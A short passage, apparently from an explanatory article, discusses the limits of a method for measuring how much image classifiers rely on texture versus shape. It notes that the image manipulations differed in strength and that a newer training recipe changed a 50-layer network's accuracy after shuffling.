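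Some of that contrast arises because the shuffling was a stronger change than the filter. By the researchers' measures, the filter left about half of the texture, while the shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape. The method also can't easily separate two features that predict the label equally well, because a model that has learned both may lose little accuracy when either one is missing. It is better suited to tracking a single cue across model sizes, since every model then gets the same change to its images. The models would also need the same training recipe, because a newer recipe raised the accuracy that the 50-layer network kept after shuffling from 28% to 62%, with no change in its size.
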